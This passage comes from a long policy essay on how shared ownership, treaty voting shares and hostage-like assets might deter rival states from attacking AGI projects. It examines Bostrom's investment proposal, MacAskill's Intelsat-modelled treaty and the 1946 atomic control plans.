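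Bostrom writes that shares are, for now, "certainly not enough" to make rivals give up their own AGI projects, though they might make those projects smaller or less urgent. He thinks a rival such as China might run its own project even if it had invested heavily in the American one and was reasonably confident that Washington would respect its property. The United States might refuse to sell its most capable AI abroad, which would leave the rival rich but dependent on someone else's technology. He can imagine a rival stepping back if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing risked human extinction, or if the American lead were so large that competing was obviously futile.

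The single-company version could also enlarge the shift in power that tempts a rival to attack. Bostrom suggests that governments could help AGI Corp win by a wide margin by subsidising it, letting it buy its competitors and restricting those competitors' access to advanced chips. Under these measures, the rival would be offered shares in the company while the company's backers tried to put it further behind. The version with several companies avoids some of this but leaves the race mostly unchanged.

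### Whether a shareholder would still attack

A 20 percent claim on profits would matter to a government that mainly feared missing out on wealth, but taxes would reduce the claim's value. Bostrom considers heavier taxes on AGI profits compatible with his proposal unless they approach 100 percent. If the host took half the profits in tax, the partner's 20 percent would be worth 10 percent of pre-tax profits. In the first row of the previous section's trust table, that would raise the trust the partner needs from 0.67 to 0.73, even though the host had broken no promise.

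The votes would matter much less. A rival with 1.7 percent could not stop AGI Corp from taking a military contract. Even a majority might not help, because the US government can use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept its orders and fill them first. The votes would therefore be of almost no use to a government that feared coercion more than poverty.

Listed shares are also a weak deterrent because a government planning sabotage could sell them first. It could not easily hide the sale of a fifth of the company, since US rules require large shareholders to report their holdings, and a sudden sale might even serve as a warning. A smaller holding would be easier to sell quietly but would deter less. If several AGI companies existed, a rival could own a little of each, as Bostrom recommends for investors who can't tell which will win. Damage to one company would then cost the rival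 less, because some of the lost business would go to the others it partly owned.

Bostrom acknowledges that if AGI brings almost unlimited wealth, a tiny share or a little charity from the winners would meet any ordinary need. He still favours larger stakes because the winners might not stay generous, such scenarios may seem too far-fetched to comfort anyone beforehand, and some people and governments care about their position relative to others. A state worried about falling behind its main rival has this last concern, and a dividend would improve its relative position only if the host's own share did not grow faster.

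Bostrom intends the proposal for the period between today's AI and full superintelligence, after which he thinks governance may have to change fundamentally. But much of the profit that makes the shares attractive would come after that point, so a rival would be paying now for income from a period the proposal is not meant to cover.

### Protection against seizure

A rival will not value shares it expects to lose, so Bostrom lists ways to make expropriation harder. Officials could repeat their pledges regularly, and a treaty could include them. The company could lobby against nationalisation and hold some of its intellectual property through overseas companies. It could also keep data centres and copies of its models abroad, where other governments could seize them if Washington broke its pledges. A later section examines this use of assets as hostages.

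He also suggests a remote off-switch that no foreign government could use alone. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key for sending regular signed messages to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed messages from four, any six countries could halt the data centres by staying silent, but five could not.

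The least technical safeguard is Bostrom's hope that powerful Americans would also own shares and would resist anything that threatened property rights in the company. Multinational firms do something similar when they bring prominent local families into a project in a country with weak courts. In the terms of the earlier model, the host would lose the support of its own elite if it broke its word, and that loss need not shrink when AGI makes the rival weaker. This safeguard is therefore one of the few answers to the commitment problem that could still work after a large shift in power.

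Shared ownership protects foreign shareholders only if the government can't separate them from domestic ones. A host that takes over the whole company hurts both, but a host that forces only Chinese holders to sell may please the Americans who buy their shares cheaply. The United States has already passed a law of this kind. In 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have the app banned, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a free-speech challenge to the law.

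The August 2025 version of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* adds the argument that American property law may protect foreigners better than a treaty would. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, leaving the other side with no remedy in American courts. But foreign shareholders can sue under the Fifth Amendment, which requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property. Bostrom acknowledges exceptions, including laws that have let the government freeze or seize foreign assets in national security crises, though often with court review or later compensation.

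Those exceptions matter most for a rival, since a confrontation over AGI would be such a crisis. Compensation may also come far too late. Bostrom recalls that the United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, in breach of a treaty, and that the Supreme Court ruled for the Sioux only in 1980, awarding them about $100 million. They have refused the money because they want the land. A government that had lost its place in the AI race might also refuse to accept money as a substitute.

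When Bostrom's paper appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that President Trump had made American guarantees worthless to foreign governments. Bostrom replied that foreigners still want American assets and that yields on 30-year US government bonds were not especially high by historical standards. The commenter answered that he and other investors buy American assets because the alternatives look worse, whatever they think of the government. Bond yields are weak evidence here, because lenders can expect Washington to repay its debts, which it has strong reasons to do, and still doubt that it would let Beijing keep a fifth of the company that built AGI.

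### A host that keeps its word but stops exports

The pledges and legal safeguards are meant mainly to protect against seizure. Almost none of them would help if AGI Corp succeeded and Washington let China keep its shares and collect its full dividends, but barred the company from selling its best models to anyone in China.

The ban would not break the government's promise not to nationalise the company or force anyone to sell their shares. A court would probably find that the government had taken no property and owed no compensation. The countries holding the off-switch could use it in response, but Bostrom imagines them using it to protect shareholders' contractual rights, which the ban would not affect. The company would lose some sales, and its American shareholders might lobby against the ban, but they could accept the loss if demand elsewhere was high. Other countries would get the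 technology only if copies of the models were held abroad, and a host country worried about theft would keep those copies out of its rival's reach.

The US already lets foreigners own shares in companies whose exports it restricts. Bostrom notes that the leading designer of AI chips is a listed company, so investors around the world can own part of it. The US government still decides which of the company's chips Chinese customers may buy.

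Bostrom's own example of a broken agreement also concerns access. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would continue full cooperation on atomic energy afterward. In 1946, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology the two countries had developed together, and Britain built its own bomb at great expense. Bostrom uses the case to show that executive agreements are unreliable. But shares in an American atomic company would not have helped Britain much either, because they would have provided dividends rather than access to the bomb.

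To solve this problem, a promise would have to cover access, perhaps by guaranteeing the partner the same models and computing time as American customers. That would revive the host's reluctance to strengthen a rival. Bostrom partly acknowledges the gap. He proposes adding arms control agreements or non-aggression pacts if other countries need firmer assurances, which suggests that he doesn't expect shares alone to provide security.

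### Foreign owners and investment rules in 2026

State funds already own parts of the leading American AI companies. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Singapore's GIC and Temasek have invested in Anthropic. SpaceX has since taken over xAI. When companies announce funding rounds, they usually name the investors but don't disclose how much each owns or what rights it has. These investments show that AI companies will accept money from foreign governments. But the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Singapore are all on good terms with Washington, so the investments are weak evidence of how the US government would treat a rival state.

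The largest companies have also separated ownership from control. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation has appointed the directors since a reorganisation in October 2025. Anthropic comes closest to the company in Bostrom's example. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October.

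Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a structure in which public investors can buy class A shares, which together have 49.9 percent of the votes on general matters. A company belonging to the seven founders holds a single share with the other 50.1 percent, and a separate trust elects most of the board. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that strategic partners hold most of another class, which has no votes except where the law requires them. A state with a fifth of the class A shares would have about 10 percent of the general votes, well above the 1.7 percent in the earlier example. The founders could still outvote it, and it would have no say over the directors the trust chooses.

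Press reports put Anthropic's possible value at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. A fifth of the company would therefore cost $300 billion to $400 billion, more than twice the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised in its history (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Few governments could afford it, and most of the money would probably go to existing shareholders rather than to the project.

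Listing gives rival states information even if they buy no shares, because a listed company has to publish it. That could reduce the guesswork that makes governments fear each other's projects, but the information may not be reassuring. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and the company warns in its filing that it will lose to competitors without it. A foreign government that already expects a sudden shift in power could take this as confirmation.

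American rules make a rival's purchase of a large stake very unlikely. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases, can block a controlling stake and sometimes a large minority one. It can also approve a purchase on condition that the investor gives up votes or access to information. A presidential memorandum of February 2025 called for using CFIUS to restrict Chinese investment in American technology. It still welcomed passive investments from all foreigners, including rivals, if they came with a claim on benefits but no votes, influence over management or access to private technical information.

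Treasury rules in force since January 2025 also forbid Americans to invest in Chinese companies that develop the most powerful AI models, although as issued they exempted most publicly traded shares. China has its own security review for foreign investment in sensitive technology, and *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, a 2025 summary of the debate, notes that the Chinese government limits foreign investment and keeps significant control over domestic companies. Foreigners can still buy some shares, such as those of the Chinese model developers Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

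### Other criticisms

One LessWrong commenter doubted that the proposal could work with China as host, because Chinese property rights are weaker and the Communist Party interferes more in companies. Bostrom answered that this makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. He's right that an open Chinese company would be better for foreigners than a closed one, but the purpose here is to keep the peace between two states that may each be ahead at different times. If a Chinese company took the lead, American leaders would also have to decide whether to attack, and shares they didn't trust would not influence that decision. China also has little reason to accept a scheme that works only while the United States is ahead.

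Another commenter expected separate projects that agreed only on a few safety standards, because Chinese companies would not want to share votes with American ones. Bostrom replied that his proposal allows for many companies. It does, but the version with many companies does the least to change the race.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objected in a comment on the same page that the proposal would reward people who had made the world more dangerous. He had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth about $1 billion because he did not want to encourage another AI laboratory. Bostrom replied that society does not usually confiscate money that people earned under the existing rules, and that governments could tax enormous gains more heavily.

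This dispute over fairness also matters for foreign shareholders. Bostrom expects AGI companies to be tempting political targets, since they may earn vast profits while being blamed for destroying jobs. He hopes that wide ownership will protect them. If voters still thought the profits unfair, foreigners would be the easiest shareholders to tax or force out, because they cannot vote in American elections, and a rival government would have the least support in Congress.

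## A treaty project with voting shares: Intelsat and MacAskill's plan for AGI

Governments could also bypass the stock market and write the shares into a treaty. In January 2026, William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, sketched such a treaty for an international project to build AGI. Forethought, the research organisation where he works, published his note as *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His model is the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), through which the United States and its allies built the first global system of communications satellites.

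### How Intelsat worked

The United States could have built a global satellite communications system alone. European governments considered threatening to launch a rival but realised they lacked the technology. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains why Washington shared anyway. The Kennedy administration wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise own a monopoly serving only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries on a global system, and in August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed an interim agreement.

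Under that agreement, which the UK Foreign Office published as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), each member paid a fixed percentage of the costs, owned the same percentage of the satellites and cast the same percentage of the votes. The negotiators based these quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic, which favoured the Americans. The United States began with about 61 percent, and COMSAT managed the system. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 percent between them, so the American share could not fall below half.

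Fourteen kinds of important decision, including the choice of satellite and the budget, also needed 12.5 percentage points of votes from other members. If the members were still deadlocked on some of them after 60 days, 8.5 points were enough, the exact total held by Canada, Japan and Australia. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but not block them for good.

Members could use the inventions made under Intelsat's contracts in the common system without paying royalties, but the agreement excluded rockets and launching. The US government controlled all the launchers the group could use. It therefore shared satellite technology with its partners but kept the technology that mattered most for the military balance, since a rocket that can put a satellite in orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead.

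Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and the Europeans accepted American control at first in return for a promise to renegotiate. The talks began in 1969. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), took effect in February 1973. It tied each member's investment share to its actual use of the satellites and capped any one governor's vote at 40 percent. The board could pass a substantive decision with two-thirds of the weighted vote, or with the support of all but three governors, whatever their weight. With 40 percent, the United States could block the first route, but the other governors could still use the second unless at least three of them withheld their support. COMSAT also lost management of the system after a transition that lasted until 1979.

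Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. Domestic and regional systems and fibre-optic cables then took much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

The United States kept its promise and gave up a majority of the votes, so Intelsat is a sharing agreement that survived a change in relative power. But the change favoured the partners, and the United States still needed them, because a global system required ground stations on their territory and radio frequencies that an international body allotted by one vote per country. No government could use a telephone satellite to dictate terms to the others, either. Advanced AI might make the host much stronger and less dependent on its partners, which never happened with Intelsat.

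### Why the Soviet Union stayed out

Washington kept the United Nations out of the 1964 negotiations, partly because it expected Soviet delegates to stall and partly because developing countries would have wanted equal votes. The Soviet Union did receive an invitation to join. According to *Intersputnik* (1972), a declassified CIA memorandum, the Soviet Union would have held 0.5 percent of the votes and the United States 61 percent.

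The Soviet Union objected to the weighted voting and to the aim of a single global system, which it saw as hostile to its own Molniya satellites. It also objected to the rule that members had to belong to the International Telecommunication Union, which shut out East Germany, North Vietnam, North Korea and the People's Republic of China. In 1967 it proposed its own organisation, Intersputnik, and in November 1971 it signed the founding agreement with eight allied countries.

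Intersputnik gave each member one vote. The CIA expected this equality to be "more apparent than real", because only the Soviet Union had the satellites and rockets, and the headquarters was in Moscow. In 1972 Intersputnik had nine members to Intelsat's 83 and was still testing a prototype satellite.

The two blocs cooperated without sharing ownership. To improve the hotline between their governments, each agreed to build an earth station that worked with the other's satellites. Yugoslavia, a socialist country outside the Soviet bloc, joined Intelsat in February 1970 with a quota of 0.10 percent, as COMSAT (1970) announced. When Intelsat officials discussed cooperation with Moscow in the 1980s, the Americans worried about losing technology. According to *Soviet space cooperation with Intelsat*, an Intelsat official answered that the Soviet Union, as a member, could invest, earn a return and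 cast one vote in the assembly, but would not automatically gain access to Intelsat's activities.

Intelsat's members were mostly American allies with no thought of attacking one another, so their good relations are not evidence that shares prevent attacks. The Soviet Union is a more relevant case because it was a rival, and offering it a tiny share failed. The failure did little harm, since neither side feared that the other would become dominant through its telephone satellites.

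### Who owns the project and who decides

MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. His project would have nine founding members. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because they are important to making chips. Taiwan is equally important, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. Other countries and large companies could join later, and the draft treaty names China among those it invites.

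The ownership shares, or equity, would be as follows:

- 52 percent for the United States;
- 15 percent for the other eight founders together;
- 10 percent in reserve for all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally among them and half by population;
- 23 percent for sale in stages to non-founding members, including companies.

Votes follow equity, except that companies and individuals get none. A simple majority settles most matters, so the United States can decide them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. The body of the plan also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty in the appendix does not. The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes choosing the company that builds the AI, setting the limits on the AI's values, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

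Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty sets the threshold at 10²⁷ floating-point operations of training computation and lets the project change it. A developer who wanted to exceed the threshold would need the project's approval and would have to accept checks that its model could not do much to automate AI research.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The founders would also hold kill switches and parts of the encrypted model weights, safeguards discussed in a later section.

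Approving outside training does not count as a major decision, so the United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could by itself allow an American company to train above the limit and refuse a Chinese one. It could also block any enforcement of the treaty against itself, because enforcement is a major decision.

MacAskill models his plan on the Intelsat of 1964, which had a built-in American majority, rather than the Intelsat of 1973. He defends the 52 percent American voting share on grounds of feasibility. He thinks Washington would not accept less, and that the most likely alternative is an AI industry dominated by the United States anyway. He admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population.

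### What China could own and block

Split among about 195 countries, the equal half of the reserve would give each roughly 0.03 percent of the project. China has about 17 percent of the world's population, which would add about 0.86 percent. Its total would be about 0.9 percent, close to the half-percent that Moscow turned down. Leaving the founders out of the division would raise this slightly, but not above 1 percent. A board seat requires more than 1 percent of the investment, so the reserve alone would not give China one.

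The plan doesn't limit how much one country may buy, although the founders could vote to keep China out. If China also bought the whole 23 percent, it would have about 24 percent of the votes and a board seat, but it would need more than a third of the votes to stop a major decision.

| Voting bloc | Share of votes | Can it block a two-thirds vote? |
|---|---|---|
| China with its part of the reserve | 0.9% | No |
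| China with the whole 23% as well | 23.9% | No |
| Every non-founding country together | 33.0% | No, by a third of a point |
| The eight smaller founders together | 15.0% | No, but four founders can block under the founders' test |
| The United States | 52.0% | Yes |

The table assumes that the reserved shares carry votes, but it is unclear whether they do for countries that take the benefits without joining. If those shares had no votes, the 23 percent China had bought would give it about 26 percent of the votes, which is still too little.

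China could not block a major decision even with the support of every other non-founding country. It would also need at least one American ally to break with the United States. The nine founders together hold 67 percent of the votes, just over two-thirds, so if they all agreed, they could amend the treaty, including the division of equity, without outside support.

Selling the shares in stages creates another problem. If the project counted only voting shares that had been bought, the United States would start with 52 out of 77, or 67.5 percent. Under the draft treaty, it could make major decisions alone until other countries had bought more than one of the 23 percentage points of equity on sale. It could also do so if companies bought all 23. The founders' test in the body of the plan would prevent this, so leaving it out of a real treaty would be a serious mistake.

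China's stake would also be expensive. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and 23 percent of that is $230 billion. Beijing would pay for data centres in the United States and allied countries without having custody of them. It would also give up its own frontier projects, which are its best alternative to the joint project.

In return, members could buy advanced chips. This is probably the most valuable part of the offer for China, which could use them to return to the race if the project cheated it. For the same reason, it's hard to imagine Washington agreeing to sell them.

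### What the plan offers countries that stay out

One of MacAskill's aims is that outsiders should benefit enough to have less reason to steal model weights, spy, race or engage in brinkmanship. A country that doesn't join can still be in good standing if it has verifiably not trained a model above the limit without permission and has not carried out cyberattacks or other aggression against members. It then receives:

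- part of the profits, through the reserve;
- paid access to models that the project chooses to open up, and trade in products developed with AI;
- a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty or to persecute people on its soil;
- a promise of a fair share of newly valuable resources, which the plan does not define.

Countries that lose their standing would lose all of this and any AI-related trade. This comes unusually close to rewarding countries directly for not attacking. Bostrom's shareholders could sabotage the company and keep their shares if nobody traced it to them. Outsiders in MacAskill's plan could also keep their benefits after untraced sabotage, but they would know in advance what they would lose if caught.

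The reserved equity would have almost no effect on a government that fears domination. In the second row of the earlier trust table, a 0.9 percent share lowers the trust a partner needs from 98 percent to only 97 percent. A 24 percent share lowers it to 79 percent, which is still a lot of trust to expect from Beijing.

Access and trade are worth more. A country that could use powerful models for medicine, industry and research would have a lot to lose, and the loss would begin at once, without waiting for dividends. But customers get that access through an API, which lets them send requests to a model on someone else's computers. The project can close the API at any time, and customers can't easily study or copy the model. A country that wants the strongest military uses would still want to steal the weights, so the plan also needs the very strong security that MacAskill asks for.

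Cutting off trade is also a weaker deterrent against an attack that works, because if a strike destroys the project, the attacker loses access to far fewer new products. The threat is strongest against a government that expects its attack to fail or to delay the project by only a few months.

The promise to respect sovereignty addresses the fear most likely to cause a preventive attack. Powell's models suggest it is also the hardest part of the treaty to enforce once the project has succeeded. The outsiders would have no kill switches or parts of the weights, and any vote to enforce the treaty would need American support. If China accepted the offer, it would be relying on that promise when it disarmed in the AI race.

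Like Bostrom's single company, the project could enlarge the shift in power that frightens outsiders. MacAskill wants it to be decisively ahead so that it can slow down at critical moments. He suggests that members might sell the most advanced chips only to the project and refuse to supply countries that are not in good standing. He accepts that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict, a disadvantage compared with a project run by the United Nations.

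### Threatening a strike to get a seat

MacAskill also thinks the United States would have reasons to share, since it would gain foreign money, talent, secure supplies of chips and some protection against power becoming too concentrated. He lists threats that other countries could make if it refused. They could withhold chip-making equipment or sell it to China, ban their citizens from working on American AI, close their markets, or build their own AGI programme on the model of Airbus. Some could threaten cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres, or even war.

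He accepts that many of these threats look very unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they believed that AGI was close and that losing the race could leave them totally disempowered. He adds that the threats might not need to be very believable, because the United States would give up so little.

Under the plan, the possibility that a country will attack helps it get the share that should discourage it from attacking. This is consistent with Fearon's model, which also bases each side's terms on what it could get by fighting. But a country that could gain a founder's seat by threatening a strike before the treaty would lose its standing if it carried one out afterwards.

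The threat is also least believable from the countries to which MacAskill offers the best terms. It's very hard to imagine the Netherlands or New Zealand bombing American data centres. China and Russia have the weapons to make the threat credible, but MacAskill gives China no founder's seat because he presumes the Americans would refuse it. If threats work, China also has a reason to make them and to demand much more than 0.9 percent.

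The chip-making countries have a better means of pressure, because they can stop selling chips. Forethought's history of Intelsat notes that the United States depends on its allies much more for AI than it did for satellites. This could win the chip-making countries better terms than the Europeans got in 1964. The history also notes that the dependence could end if the United States built its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. The chip-making countries might therefore lose their bargaining power at about the time they most needed it.

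### Renegotiating after AGI

Like the 1964 agreement, MacAskill's treaty would be temporary. The members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's partners gained from waiting because their position was improving. In an AGI project, the host could be far stronger by the final negotiations and no longer need to give its partners votes.

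Forethought's history covers part of this problem. It says the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if it expects its dominance to grow, and it leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage. The later plan relies on the kill switches and divided weights for enforcement, and its voting rules provide no backup if those fail.

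MacAskill thinks governments are more likely to create the project if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI. His examples are a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency within a year and an economy that doubles every year. A paper share would be worth least in this case, because power would shift fastest. If leaders expect AI to matter only as much as electricity, a share would be much safer, but they would have less reason to set up the project. MacAskill thinks this second case is more likely.

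### Objections and replies

A reader of the Intelsat history objected that a multilateral project would struggle to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make it undesirable. MacAskill's plan partly addresses this with encrypted weights, heavy security and restricted access for outsiders, though he still considers having more participants a security disadvantage compared with a project run by the United States alone. Each of these precautions also takes away something that would have made a stake in the project valuable to a rival.

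Bostrom claims that selling shares in companies would be more inclusive and more practical than an Intelsat-style project, especially if AGI comes soon, and his company could list without waiting for nine governments to agree. MacAskill's plan in effect addresses this by keeping the founding group small, as Washington did with Intelsat in 1964. Intelsat still took two years to get from the American law to the signed agreement, which may be too slow for a technology that changes month by month. Neither proposal would let a rival block decisions. It could hold a fifth of the profits but almost no votes under Bostrom's proposal, and nearly a quarter of the votes but no veto under MacAskill's.

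Another reader asked whether the OECD, whose members are mainly rich democracies, could host the project. The OECD already has a secretariat and would bring in a wider group of allies. But China is not a member, so the move would not improve relations between the two leading AI powers.

MacAskill himself worries about bureaucracy, incompetence and the concentration of power, and describes the note as work in progress that he doesn't plan to continue. In the footnotes to the newsletter version of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he writes that he has become more hesitant since drafting it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would be enough to make AI systems safe. He also suspects that the United States would reject kill switches in foreign hands, and suggests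 that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

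## Placing valuable assets within a rival's reach: the atomic plan of 1946 and its AI versions

MacAskill's idea of letting each founder destroy its own chips resembles the old practice of kings sending their children to live at a rival's court, where the rival could kill them if the king broke a treaty. Hostages in the economic sense are named after this practice. In the earlier model, they raise h, the amount the host forfeits by breaking its word.

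### What makes a good hostage

Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped the theory of nuclear deterrence, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving an opponent power over them. In one of his examples, a kidnapper wants to free his victim but fears the victim will go to the police. The kidnapper can't trust a promise of silence, because the victim will have no reason to keep it once free. But if the victim confesses to something shameful, the kidnapper can blackmail him, and so can safely let him go. Schelling saw the nuclear standoff as a hostage exchange on the largest possible scale, with each side's population exposed to the other's weapons.

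Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in a 1983 article, *Credible Commitments*. If a supplier builds a plant that can serve only one customer, the customer could cancel and leave the supplier with a useless plant. So the customer gives the supplier a hostage, something the customer will lose if it cancels. But the supplier may then provoke a quarrel to keep the hostage. Williamson gives the example of a king who has two daughters, one beautiful and one plain, and loves them equally. He should send the plain one as a hostage, because the king who receives her will be less tempted to keep her.

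Suppose the hostage is worth 60 to the giver, and the taker expects to gain 40 from keeping the agreement going. If the hostage is also worth 60 to the taker, the taker gains more by inventing a breach and keeping the hostage. If it is worth only 5 to the taker, the agreement can last, and the giver has just as much reason to comply because it would still lose something it values at 60.

Firms usually gain little from hurting a trading partner, but a state might want to destroy a rival's assets even if it has no use for them, because the loss would slow the rival down. An asset given as a hostage is therefore safe only if the state holding it would lose more from breaking the agreement than it would gain from weakening its rival.

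### Atomic plants in every country

In March 1946 the US State Department published *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a plan to put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under international ownership. Under-secretary of state Dean Acheson led the committee responsible for it. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, did most of the technical thinking, much of it inspired by Robert Oppenheimer. Under the plan, an Atomic Development Authority overseen by the United Nations would own and run the separation plants, the larger reactors and the stockpiles of bomb material. Countries would keep the safer activities, such as research with small reactors.

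The consultants accepted that the Authority could not defend its plants against the host country's army, and that a UN guard would be little more than a token. They therefore wanted the charter to spread the plants among the nations, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have "similar facilities and materials situated within their own borders". In 1946 the main American plants and laboratories were all in the United States, and other countries could rely only on American good intentions or their own secret programmes.

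The other half of the protection was time, because the consultants estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to matter in a war. Keeping stockpiles small and diluting material so that it would not work in a bomb would help preserve that delay. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning. The plants that made bomb material would be divided among countries on strategic grounds, though each country could choose the site within its borders and use the electricity.

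This arrangement deters seizure more by balancing countries' capabilities than by holding their assets hostage. A country that seized the plants on its territory would lose nothing it had handed over, but other countries would then be free to seize the plants on theirs. This protection would work even if the Authority and the United Nations had both collapsed, a case the consultants planned for, whereas Bostrom's dividends and MacAskill's votes would then be worthless.

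Spreading the plants would also have spread the means of making bombs, and countries without plants would have had none to seize in response. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the UN, estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but only 12 months with a seized plant, and perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret. The balance therefore depended on every country noticing a seizure immediately and starting from a roughly equal position.

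### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to negotiate. Baruch's speech to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international Authority and the wide distribution of plants but made punishment central. Nations would agree in advance on severe penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender.

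Lilienthal's board had tried to make seizure pointless without anyone having to act together. Baruch's penalties required governments to agree that a violation had happened and then to enforce the punishment, which could mean war if the violator was a great power. Abolishing the veto would not have made anyone more willing to fight that war. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

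The Soviet government had made the veto a condition of joining the United Nations. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who was a scientific adviser to the French delegation, recalls in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) that nine of the commission's 12 members leaned towards the United States and only Poland sided with the Soviet Union. The Soviet government knew that without a veto it would have to submit to a majority friendly to its main rival.

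### Who had to go first

The two sides also disagreed about the order of the steps. Under the American plan, the United States would hand over its technical knowledge first, then its plants and bomb material, and finally its weapons laboratories and finished bombs. The plan's covering letter, in *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), proposed disclosing even that knowledge in at least four stages. The Authority would first survey the world's uranium, which meant sending foreign staff into the Soviet Union long before the United States gave up any bombs.

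The consultants thought the exact timing of the transition should be negotiated. They expected the American monopoly to end anyway, and wrote that the situation would have changed profoundly within five to twenty years. But *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that dangerous plants would remain in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan broke down halfway. Soviet readers could also see that a breakdown would leave the United States with this advantage.

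Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch on 19 June with the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (UN, 1946), which reversed the order of Baruch's plan by putting disarmament first. Countries would destroy their existing bombs within three months of ratifying the convention and pass laws punishing their own violators within six months. Gromyko offered no international inspection. Only the United States had bombs, so it would have had to disarm in reliance on a Soviet promise.

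Each government was asking the other to give up its main protection first. The United States was sending its wartime army home and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. The Soviet Union relied on secrecy about the locations of its factories and bases to protect them from American bombers, and inspectors would have discovered those locations. Even a plan that left both sides safe once completed would have left one of them exposed while it was being carried out.

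Moscow softened its position slightly. Historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center) uses documents from Stalin's papers to show that a Soviet scientist, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned in October 1946 that his country seemed to oppose any verification. The next month, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. In June 1947 Gromyko offered a control commission that would inspect mines and plants periodically, while countries kept ownership of them. By then the UN Atomic Energy Commission had adopted the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council had stopped them from going further. The UN commission reported a deadlock in May 1948. Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972) records that discussions dragged on until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union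 had tested its own bomb.

Holloway's evidence suggests that a fairer timetable would not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the first Soviet reactor started up within days of the vote. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin expected Truman to keep his. The Soviet Union could end the American lead on its own in a few years, so it had little reason to accept a plan that preserved the lead for an uncertain period. Baruch's timetable confirmed Stalin's existing suspicion and gave him a respectable reason to refuse.

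### Promises from a state that may become dominant

The AI proposals face a harder version of the same problem, because a leader in AI might become stronger during the transition instead of losing its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling", even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage.

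They identify two problems. The *power shift* problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may be too small to restrain a much richer and stronger United States later. The *type shift* problem is that the government's goals may change, either because a new president wants different things or because the prospect of easy dominance changes the current president's ambitions.

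The second problem can be quantified. Suppose the rival would lose c by attacking now and V by being trampled, and a peaceful government has a probability p of turning aggressive by the time it has the advantage. The rival holds off only if p is no more than c/V. This is the earlier trust condition for a partner with no share, restated from the rival's position. Where that condition required 98 percent trust, the rival can tolerate at most a 2 percent risk. A foreign government that has watched American policy swing between presidents would struggle to put the risk below that.

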